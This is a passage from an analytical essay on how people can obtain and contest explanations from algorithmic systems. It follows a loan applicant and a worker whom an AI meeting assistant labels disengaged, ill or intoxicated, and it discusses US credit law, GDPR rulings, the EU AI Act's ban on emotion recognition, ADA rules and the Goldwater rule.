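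Dana can't learn from either notice what would have got her the loan. If any one of her three weak factors had matched the average for applicants who just passed, she would have gained at most 30 points and reached 125. If two had matched it, she would have reached 150 at most. She would have needed all three to match, so no single reason passes the "but for" test, even as an explanation of the refusal.

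### When the model is more complex

On this scorecard, a late payment lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the applicant's file. In a more complex model, the effect of one fact can depend on the others, so no factor has a fixed number of points for the bank to compare. Suppose a model predicts default risk from whether an applicant has paid late, uses most of their credit limit, and has recently moved. All three are true of Dana.

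| Facts that are true of the applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Late payments | 5% |
| High credit use | 10% |
| Recent move | 12% |
| High credit use and recent move | 16% |
| Late payments and recent move | 18% |
| Late payments and high credit use | 24% |
| All three (Dana) | 30% |

The bank could start with a clean record and see how much each fact alone raises the risk. It could instead start with Dana's record and see how much removing each fact lowers the risk. Or it could calculate Shapley values by adding the three facts in every possible order and averaging the increase each one produces.

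| Method | Late payments | High credit use | Recent move | Principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one fact to a clean record | 1 | 6 | 8 | Recent move |
| Remove one fact from Dana's record | 14 | 12 | 6 | Late payments |
| Average over every order | 8.3 | 9.8 | 7.8 | High credit use |

The figures are percentage points of risk. Each method ranks a different fact first, but all three use the model's exact predictions, so checking them against the model would not show that any of them was wrong. They answer different questions. Removing facts from Dana's own record shows which change would have lowered her risk most, while adding facts to a clean record shows which fact is most damaging for an otherwise good applicant.

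The commentary also allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of either scorecard method. This test is hard to apply to a model that doesn't assign separate points to each factor, and the two approved methods can give different results, as they did for Dana's late payments.

Some lenders explain a complex model after the fact with techniques that only approximate it, which adds another source of error. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), which the bureau has also withdrawn, warned that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. It added that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate explanation by saying it doesn't understand its own technology.

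### What the United States changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, together with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), raises no specific objection to either. It argues that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and it describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the bureau does not plan to prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn documents.

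GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), a report by the congressional watchdog, points to a possible procedural problem with the withdrawal. A major rule should normally take effect no sooner than 60 days after Congress receives it, but Congress received this one in October 2025, five months after its stated effective date.

The circulars only interpreted the law. The statute, Regulation B's section on notices and the official commentary on that section remain in force, so Dana's bank still has to give her specific and accurate reasons, whether it uses a paper scorecard or a neural network. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how those duties apply to algorithms. Lenders may care more about the bureau's promise not to prioritize enforcement.

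The CFPB did change other parts of Regulation B in an April rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group without adequate justification. The new text covers neutral criteria only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to favor or disfavor people on that basis.

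The new rule makes notices less useful to some applicants, although their contents stay the same. Circular 2023-03 described notices as a way to detect discrimination and to help people correct mistakes and improve their credit. An applicant who learns that length of residence counted against her, and can show that this factor disproportionately harms people of her national origin, no longer has an ECOA claim on that ground alone. A separate rule in May 2026 also dropped the requirement that lenders report to the government why they denied small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

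A 2024 circular, also withdrawn in 2025, was closer to the running case because it covered background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. The FCRA still applies to employers who act on consumer reports. An assistant that analyzes only the employer's own recordings, for the employer's use, probably doesn't produce such a report, but a company that gathers data about workers from many sources and sells scores to employers might.

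### When the score is the decision

The European Union's rules come from the GDPR, its data protection law, which also applies outside credit. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely determine how these provisions apply to credit scores.

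The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, applicants could get no explanation, because the lender that made the final decision might not know how the score worked, and the credit bureau that did know could deny having decided anything.

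The second ruling dealt with what the explanation must contain. A customer in Austria couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's summary, an Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the company had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the check, or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

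On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* that a customer can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a result such as a credit profile (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

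If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which settles the question by weighing the company's interests against the person's (Stibbe, *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*).

Both rulings interpret the GDPR as it stood at the time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to use when they are necessary for a contract. The published proposal did not remove the right to information about the logic or rule out treating a score as a decision, but any version the EU adopts could differ.

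The European explanation goes further than the American one because it covers how the company used the data as well as which factors mattered, but it still explains the score rather than Dana's behaviour. If the company tells Dana that her score would have passed had she never paid late, it can test that claim by running its scoring system again with different data. Nobody can run the same kind of test on the claim that she would have paid on time if she hadn't been ill, because that claim is about what Dana would have done in different circumstances.

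### Would a credit-style notice help the worker?

Suppose the manager lowers the worker's performance rating because of the assistant's note, and the employer voluntarily follows the rules of Regulation B. The employer would have to notify the worker within 30 days and give the factors the assistant actually used, such as two unanswered questions and unclear speech. It would not be enough to write that the AI had flagged a problem or that the worker had fallen below a threshold. If the manager had also relied on seeing the worker read the news during earlier meetings, the notice would have to include that.

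Such a notice would be useful because the worker might recognize the meeting at once and remember that the microphone kept cutting out. The employer would also have to take responsibility for the explanation, as the bank does for Dana's, instead of referring the worker to the software company. How the worker could then get the record corrected is a separate matter.

The requirement to describe factors "actually scored" works less well when one of those factors is itself an inference about the worker. Suppose the assistant turns each week's recordings into an engagement score, and the personnel department includes that score in a formula for bonuses. The employer could accurately give "engagement score" as a reason for a smaller bonus, but the worker would learn almost nothing from it, and the credit commentary wouldn't require the employer to explain how the score counted against them. If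 the factor was "probable illness", an accurate notice would also reveal an inference that the employer perhaps should never have made.

If European law applies, it is stronger here, because an explanation of the procedure should cover how the system used the recordings to produce the engagement score. For example, the worker would need to know that a silence of more than five seconds lowers the score, not just that the score was low.

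A language model poses a different problem because it has no list of factors with points. Anyone with the scorecard can add up Dana's 95 points, but a chatbot's account of why it chose "disengaged" may be only plausible text, as Lee's experiment with the exam answers suggested. It would be accurate to say that the model repeatedly picked a likely next token, but that would not help the worker either.

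The employer could test the model by changing one detail at a time. Suppose disengagement is the model's first explanation in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 6 of 20 when the prompt adds that the worker's connection was failing. That would be good evidence that the missing connection log affected the note, and it resembles the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. But it would be evidence only about the model's output, and the worker might still have been disengaged as well as badly connected.

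Credit scores can also be checked against outcomes, because a lender eventually learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans. The commentary in the April 2026 rule requires lenders whose scoring systems use age to validate those systems on their own data, and to repeat this often enough to keep them statistically sound. One suggested method is to compare the rate of late payment in each range of scores, which is close to a calibration check. Lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so they face a version of the verification bias described earlier. Employers have no comparable record of whether a worker was disengaged, and a notice can't provide one.

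The hardest part of the analogy is deciding when the employer would have to send a notice. Dana applied for a loan on a particular day and the bank refused it, so the 30 days have a clear starting point. The worker didn't apply for anything, and although a lower rating or a dismissal could count as the adverse action, a manager who sends shorter replies and gives the best client to someone else may not realize they have made a decision.

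The SCHUFA ruling partly answers this, because it considers how heavily the recipient relied on a score as well as who made the final decision. If a manager disciplines the worker based on the note alone, and the consequences are serious, a court might by the same reasoning treat the note as the decision. That would extend the ruling beyond credit bureaus that supply scores to other companies. If the manager first listens to the recording and asks the worker what happened, the decision is probably no longer based solely on automated processing. The worker then gets a better hearing but may lose the right to learn how the assistant produced the note.

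## How can a person contest a probable explanation?

Telling the manager "I was sober" doesn't refute a 7 percent probability of intoxication, because the worker is sober in 124 of the 134 meetings with the pattern. The worker can still ask the manager to replace the estimate with better evidence, such as a clean breath test. The worker can also argue that the estimate was wrong from the start, or that the manager misused it.

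### What is open to challenge

| What the worker challenges | What the worker might show | Probability of intoxication afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The observed behavior | A recording from the worker's own laptop has clear speech | 0.1% |
| The reference class | Intoxication is only a quarter as common in morning meetings | 2% |
| The omitted alternatives | The connection was failing | 0.6% |
| The system's validity here | Nobody has tested it on video calls | Unknown |
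| The use of the result | The manager began disciplinary action on the note alone | Still 7% |

The first figure uses the meetings without the pattern, of which about 10 in 9,866 involve an intoxicated worker. The second uses a base rate of 5 in 10,000 meetings instead of 20. The third uses the earlier figures for a failing line (20 percent for workers in none of the named states and 24 percent for disengaged ones), along with 44 percent for ill workers and 60 percent for intoxicated ones. If the states are as common as before, the probability of disengagement falls from 37 to 12 percent, and "none of these" rises from 33 to 86 percent. The connection log would therefore count against all three named causes.

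Challenging the system's validity is harder, because the vendor and the employer hold the test results. A lawsuit can force them to disclose some of those results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. A magistrate judge held in May 2026 that lawyer-client privilege may protect bias tests prepared at a lawyer's direction, but not the underlying facts about how the tools performed, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

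A correct estimate can still be misused, as the last row of the table shows. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, proposes separate duties for collecting the inputs, producing the attribution and using it. These duties accumulate as a system moves from one stage to the next. Under this approach, the worker could accept the 7 percent estimate and still object that it is too weak a basis for a disciplinary hearing.

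### What a rebuttal costs

Suppose low blood sugar caused the slurring, and the worker's glucose monitor recorded it. The reading would explain the worker's behavior in the meeting better than anything the assistant considered, but showing it to the manager would reveal that the worker has diabetes. Someone whose psychiatric medication slurs their speech faces the same choice, and may prefer being wrongly suspected of drinking to having their treatment on record.

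Information disclosed in this way can later reach other people, as a 2012 US appeals court case shows. Gary Messier, a programmer on assignment at Thrivent Financial, missed work without calling, and the agency that employed him emailed to ask what was going on. He replied that he suffered from migraines. He later had trouble finding a job and hired a reference-checking company, which learned about the migraines from Thrivent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued Thrivent and lost. US disability law requires employers to keep what they learn from medical inquiries confidential, but the court held that asking an absent worker what was going on was not a medical inquiry.

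An appeals procedure can also make workers who stay silent look more suspicious. Suppose 100 of the 124 sober workers clear themselves with a test or a medical record. The 34 people who remain include all 10 who had been drinking, so the probability that a silent worker was intoxicated rises from 7 to 29 percent. A worker who wants to keep epilepsy private is worse off than before anyone could appeal. An independent doctor could reduce this harm by checking the medical evidence and telling the employer only that the label should be withdrawn. The employer would also have to agree not to treat silence as an admission.

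### A challenge the same day, and one six months later

Suppose the meeting starts at 10:00 and the worker receives a copy of the note at 11:15. A breath test at 11:45 reads zero. Blood alcohol typically falls by about 0.015 grams per deciliter an hour, so the worker's level at 10:00 was probably no higher than 0.026, about a third of the usual US driving limit. An administrator finds the connection fault in the log, and a colleague remembers the audio cutting out. The manager withdraws the note before anyone has acted on it.

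At 16:00 the same test would have been much weaker evidence, because a person whose blood alcohol was at the 0.08 limit at 10:00 would typically reach zero by about 15:20. A urine test for a by-product of alcohol can detect drinking a day or more later, but a positive result could come from wine the night before.

Suppose the worker discovers the note six months later, after losing a promotion. The company deleted the connection log after 30 days and the recording after 90. The vendor has replaced the model twice, so running the assistant again would not show how the old version reached its answer. The manager has copied "possible alcohol issue" into an annual review and left out the percentage.

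The worker can no longer prove that the line was bad, but can still point out that the note omitted "none of these", that nobody validated the system on this workforce, and that the review turned a 7 percent possibility into an "issue". Requiring proof of sobriety at this stage would be unfair, because the employer controlled the evidence and deleted it.

### Disputing a file under US law

US credit-reporting law grew partly out of worries about files on people's private conduct. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1969, he described a company with dossiers on 45 million people. The dossiers covered drinking, marital trouble and adultery, and much of the information came from neighbors.

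Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a reporting agency must investigate a disputed entry in a person's file free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends relevant information during that time. Within five business days, it must pass the dispute to whoever supplied the entry. It must consider everything relevant the person submits, and correct or delete the entry if it is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. The agency can dismiss a dispute as frivolous, for example because the person gave too little information, but it must then explain why and identify what is missing.

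The effect of the requirement to delete unverifiable information depends on what counts as the entry. If the entry is "the worker was disengaged", the agency must delete it, because there is no agreed test for "disengaged" and so nobody can verify it. But if the entry is "the software estimated a 37 percent probability of disengagement", the agency can verify it by looking up the output.

Ordinary credit disputes can usually be checked against records, but no such record exists of a person's attention. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report showed a growing debt after the card issuer had credited the fees and interest back to her. The court let her claim of inadequate reinvestigation proceed against three agencies. In her case, the account records can settle what she owed.

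If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, the person can add a short statement to the file. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the person write it. The worker might write: "My connection failed during this meeting and I did not hear two questions. I had not been drinking. Nobody tested me, and the software did not have the connection log." Later reports containing the disputed entry must include this statement or an accurate summary. The entry stays in the file, and a reader who has seen the word "intoxicated" may not give the statement equal weight.

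### Has a court applied these rights to AI profiles?

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers profiles made by AI. The Act's definition of a report includes information on "personal characteristics". In Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, two job applicants allege that Eightfold AI gathers data about candidates from many sources and scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. They say candidates can't see or correct the reports. The platform also allegedly labels candidates with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

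Eightfold denies the allegations. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that legislators, not courts, should decide whether to extend the law to companies that build such tools.

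An older ruling from the same federal district may help Eightfold. It held that LinkedIn's search for a candidate's possible references did not produce consumer reports (Mintz, *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a*, 2015). But LinkedIn's information came from its own users, and Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold draws on outside sources.

The judge heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. The judge had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case around the start of September, so the applicants' theory was still untested. Even a win for them would probably not help the worker, because the worker's employer analyzes only its own recordings.

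California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, fits the running case better. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss workers based solely on an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, for example from work samples, evaluations or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

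"Incomplete" and "misleading" are useful grounds for contesting a probability. A note that omits a failing connection is incomplete even if each percentage follows from the data the assistant had. The requirement to corroborate also puts the burden on the employer, so the worker may not have to reveal a medical condition. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the date the law takes effect. The law covers discipline and dismissal, so it may not help a worker who only loses interesting assignments.

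A person can sometimes use discrimination law to contest a label that is a proxy for a disability. In June 2026 the court in *Mobley* let an applicant's disability claim proceed. The applicant alleges that Workday's tools penalize employment gaps correlated with medical leave.

### Correcting an inference in Europe

Under the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. The CJEU has twice considered whether an assessment of someone counts as that person's data. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see an official's legal analysis of their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the legal analysis was not.

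In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because opinions about a person can be personal data. A note that a worker was probably drunk is much more like an examiner's comment than a legal analysis, so the GDPR very likely covers it.

Correcting the note is harder than establishing that it is personal data. The Court said Nowak couldn't use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam, but a candidate could have a script corrected if it had been mixed up with someone else's. By analogy, the worker could demand a correction if the assistant had analyzed a colleague's voice by mistake. If it analyzed the right voice and the note accurately records its output, the employer can argue there is nothing to correct.

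European data protection authorities addressed this problem in guidelines they revised in 2018. In their example, a doctor's computer puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. If the patient never develops the disease, the classification isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it may still be statistically correct. But the patient can add a statement to the record, for instance one based on a more advanced system that uses more information. The worker could likewise add the connection log and a new estimate that takes it into account.

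The GDPR also lets people contest the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers and have a human review them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person also took part. It entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Systems that evaluate workers' performance and behavior count as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for such systems to December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the same classification, workers probably can't rely on it before then. Article 86 also doesn't give them a right to a correction.

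### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law protects people's raw data much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions.

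Under their proposal, a company would have to justify three things before using such an inference. For the assistant's note, the employer would have to explain why a worker's voice is an acceptable basis for judging sobriety, explain why it needs that judgment to manage performance, and show that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The worker could then challenge the inference as unreasonable. This solves part of the logical problem, because a worker wouldn't have to prove an inference false to object to it.

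Companies can object that the explanations would reveal trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge. Lawyers can also argue that a new right is unnecessary, since *Nowak* brought opinions within data protection law and the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy. That argument is weaker when applied to the assistant's note, because an employer could satisfy a narrow reading of "accuracy" just by recording the model's output correctly.

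A more serious problem is that a reasonable inference can still be wrong about one person. A well-validated system might meet all three requirements and still give this worker 7 percent because it has no access to the connection log. A justification written before the meeting can't take account of evidence that appears afterwards, and it could make a weak guess look official. Horiuchi warns of a related risk, that calling every such output "mental data" turns a disputed interpretation into an officially certified fact. The worker would therefore need a way to challenge the individual result.

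### Do people appeal, and do reviewers change anything?

Nobody appears to have measured how often workers successfully contest an AI system's explanation of their behavior. Figures do exist for appeals against health insurance refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved. KFF, a US health-policy research organization, found that people appealed fewer than 1 percent of the claims refused by insurers on the federal marketplace in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44 percent of the refusals appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public program for older Americans, insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the ones appealed.

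These reversal rates don't show how many refusals were wrong, because people probably appeal their strongest cases. But even if the Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appealed were wrong only half as often as the appealed ones, more than a million wrong refusals would have gone uncorrected. An employer that reports few appeals against its meeting assistant has not shown that the assistant is accurate.

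People contest more errors when they can see their files and have help. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a trained assistant. Of these, 262 filed disputes, and about four in five of those got at least one change. Most workers have no such assistant, and errors on a credit report are easier to prove than errors in an explanation of why someone behaved as they did.

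Evidence on human reviewers is mixed. In Poland, a government system sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Job-center staff could override the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. That alone doesn't prove staff deferred too much, since the system could have been right. A 2023 experiment provides more direct evidence because the researchers knew the correct answers. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggested one was right, and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

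Michigan's unemployment agency made a mistake more like the assistant's. From 2013 to 2015, its MiDAS software treated discrepancies in people's records as evidence of deliberate fraud. The agency later reviewed the accusations and found that 85 percent of the 40,195 made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff took some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but human involvement did not make the accusations reliable.

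Reviewers can do better when they have information the system lacks. A 2020 study examined a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Call workers, who could also consult the caller's report and the family's records, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong.

California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect in January 2027, set useful conditions for a human appeal. According to a summary by the software-industry group BSA, the reviewer must examine the output and other relevant information, consider what the person submits, know how to interpret the output, and have the authority to change the decision. The radiology experiment suggests that the reviewer in the running case should also listen to the recording and read the connection log before seeing the assistant's label. The manager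 who forwarded the note would be a poor reviewer, because people who have explained a belief tend to keep it even after the evidence for it is discredited.

### What a workable procedure must record

A reviewer can't reconstruct the note from the word "intoxicated". The employer has to save the relevant details when the assistant produces it.

| What to record | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
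| The recording, transcript and other inputs, including any that were missing | To check the behavior and find out whether the assistant had the connection log |
| Every alternative considered, with its probability, including "none of these" | To see what the assistant left out |
| The base rates and the group they came from, if the system used any | To challenge the reference class |
| The model version, settings and exact instructions | To test the system that produced the note instead of its replacement |
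| The validation results for this use and population | To judge whether the percentages mean anything |
| Every person and program that received the note, and any decision that used it | To correct copies and reconsider decisions |
| The worker's response, the reviewer's reasons and the outcome | To stop the same dispute from starting again |

The employer should keep the inputs for as long as it keeps the label. If it deletes the recording after 90 days to protect workers' privacy, it should delete the note and everything copied from it at the same time. Otherwise the accusation stays on file after the evidence a worker could use to contest it is gone. When a worker files a challenge, the employer should immediately preserve the relevant log and recording, and stop using the label until the reviewer has decided.

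A correction also has to reach everywhere the note was sent or used. If the manager forwarded it to two people in personnel, copied it into an annual review and let it lower an engagement score used for bonuses, deleting the original email leaves the copies and the score unchanged. The GDPR generally requires an organization to tell each recipient about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under the FCRA, a person can ask the agency to notify anyone they name who received the report for employment purposes in the previous two years. Both rules work only if somebody kept a list of recipients. The employer should also recalculate the score and reconsider the bonus, since telling people that the label was wrong doesn't undo a decision based on it.

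The label can also come back if an assistant summarizing the year's meetings in December analyzes the same recording and produces "possible intoxication" again. Under credit law, an agency can't restore a deleted entry unless whoever supplied it certifies that it is complete and accurate. If the agency restores the entry, it must tell the person within five business days. In a case brought by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a court held that spreading inaccurate information in credit reports can itself be a concrete harm, and let a claim about improperly restored entries proceed (Orrick, 2025). The employer could similarly mark the meeting as reviewed, attach the connection log, and block the assistant from attributing those missed questions to alcohol again without new evidence.

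## When should no explanation be offered at all?

Even a worker who wins an appeal loses time and perhaps some privacy. If the assistant had only described the meeting, the worker would have had nothing to appeal. In some settings the law already forbids software to go beyond description, and American psychiatrists have a rule against explaining people they haven't examined.

### Europe's ban on inferring emotions at work

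Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets "emotions" and "workplace" broadly, so the ban covers job applicants and people who work online. Employers may not use software that reads a team's emotional tone from voices and faces on video calls, and schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. A call center may track anger in its customers but not in its employees.

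An employer may not measure boredom either, unless a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, for example around machinery or chemicals. Even then, it may not use the data to judge anyone's performance. Using the assistant to infer "disengagement" from the worker's voice or face would therefore very probably be illegal in an EU workplace.

The Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, so an employer can't justify scanning its staff for burnout or depression as a medical use. "Safety" covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud.

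The ban has a large gap because the Commission limits it to inferences from biometric data, which include faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm, and excludes the analysis of written text. Article 5 doesn't state this limit, which the Commission takes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. On this reading, the ban applies if the assistant infers disengagement from the worker's tone of voice, but not if it uses a transcript. The ban also doesn't cover a chatbot that relies on the manager's typed description. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, as Horiuchi points out, and the CJEU could read Article 5 differently.

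The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is also unclear whether the ban covers a system that mainly transcribes meetings and infers emotions only as a secondary function. This uncertainty directly affects the running case. Data protection law may still apply to such a system. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in voice recordings.

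The Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and that employers and schools have power over the people they would use it on. Prégent (2026) argues in *Emotional privacy* that the Act relies mainly on technical unreliability and the handling of data, and that a fully working system would cause additional harms. An employer could reliably detect boredom that workers now keep to themselves out of politeness or prudence. If unreliability were the only objection, the case for the ban would weaken as models improved.

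### Tired, sick or drunk

Under the Act's preamble, emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue. The European Commission adds that identifying whether someone is sick or warning a tired driver to take a break is not emotion recognition. The Commission's discussion of the ban doesn't mention intoxication. Alcohol acts on the body and a breath test can measure it, so intoxication seems closer to fatigue than to anger and probably falls outside the ban.

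The ban therefore probably covers only "disengaged", the mildest of the assistant's three labels. "Ill" and "intoxicated" could do the worker much more harm. Vendors also have a reason to choose words for physical states, because drooping eyelids could support either "tired", which the ban allows, or "bored", which it doesn't. The Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, but it offers no test for telling boredom from fatigue.

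Systems outside the ban may still count as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that infers disease from patients' gait as high-risk, so software that infers illness from a voice would probably count too. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a workplace tool can also qualify without making the decision itself, as long as a human decision-maker relies on it significantly. Systems used only for safety are exempt from the employment category, as are some that help workers with their tasks and show the results only to them. The guidelines are a draft, and the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

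### Data that reveal health indirectly

The GDPR protects health data more strictly than most other personal data. Article 9 bars organizations from processing this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Three CJEU rulings suggest that this rule also covers a guess about a worker's illness.

In 2022 the Court considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, which Article 9 also protects, and the Court held that Article 9 covers information revealed indirectly. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines on Amazon were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else, because a certain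 degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough.

An employer therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its assistant used the word "probably", or that the worker turned out to be well. The Court hasn't set a minimum probability, so 22 percent may or may not be enough. If it is, the employer needs an exception. Consent is a weak basis because few workers can freely refuse their employer, and the exception for occupational medicine requires someone bound by professional secrecy, which a line manager isn't.

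Intoxication is harder to classify. Having one drink too many at lunch is little evidence of a person's health, but the phrase "possible alcohol issue", which the manager copied into the annual review, suggests dependence, a medical condition.

### Medical inquiries and perceived disabilities in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers with at least 15 staff from requiring a medical examination, or asking whether an employee has a disability, unless doing so is job-related and consistent with business necessity. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2000 guidance, an employer generally needs objective evidence that a medical condition will impair the employee's ability to do the job or will create a direct threat. A manager may ask whether a worker feels all right or has been drinking, but a breath test for alcohol is a medical examination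 and needs a justification.

Software that analyzes a worker's voice for signs of illness doesn't fit easily into this scheme, since it doesn't ask the worker questions or give them a test. The closest precedent may be *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2005. The company gave employees who wanted promotion a psychological test that clinicians use to diagnose mental illness, but argued that it was only measuring personality traits. The court held that the test was a medical examination because its designers had intended it, at least in part, to reveal mental illness. By that reasoning, a tool built to detect depression in a voice could be a medical examination, but it's less clear whether a general assistant that occasionally guesses at illness would be.

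The ADA also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment. If the manager reads "illness", assumes it means multiple sclerosis and dismisses a healthy worker for it, the worker can sue. The protection doesn't cover a perceived impairment that is both minor and likely to last six months or less, such as flu. Being drunk once isn't an impairment in this sense either, and employers may forbid alcohol at work. A worker falsely labeled drunk may therefore have less protection under the ADA than one falsely labeled chronically ill.

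### The Goldwater rule

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 answered no, and some diagnosed him without having met him. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater rule. Under this rule, a psychiatrist may discuss mental illness in general but may not give a professional opinion about a public figure without having examined that person and obtained proper authorization.

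The association defends the rule by arguing that a psychiatrist who diagnoses someone from a distance skips the methods that give psychiatric opinions their authority, ignores the person's wish for privacy, and can stigmatize patients who have the same condition. In 2017 its ethics committee confirmed that the rule covers any professional opinion about a public figure's mental state, even one that doesn't include a diagnosis.

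The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam disputed the first of these grounds in 2018. They argued that interviews are often less informative than the rule assumes, because people can mislead an interviewer, and that records and reports from acquaintances can support a sound judgment. Other critics think the rule keeps experts from speaking when the public most needs a warning. The psychiatrist Bandy Lee, who edited a 2017 book in which mental health professionals assessed Donald Trump, maintains that judging whether someone is dangerous differs from diagnosing them.

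The rule binds psychiatrists who belong to the association, not software or managers. Its reasons still apply to the assistant, which neither examined the worker nor had permission to give an opinion. The reply about records does little to help the assistant, because a president leaves decades of public conduct to study, while the assistant has only one meeting to go on. Even with a good record, it would still lack permission.

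### Can statistics justify blaming one person?

Several philosophers hold that some evidence can't justify blaming a person, no matter how probable it makes their guilt. Their argument applies to the assistant's note as follows.

1. To blame someone, you must believe that they did it. Thinking it likely is not enough.
2. Facts about how often other people do such things can make it likely that this person did, but they can't justify believing it.
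3. The assistant's label relies on facts of this kind.
4. So the manager may not blame the worker on the strength of the label.

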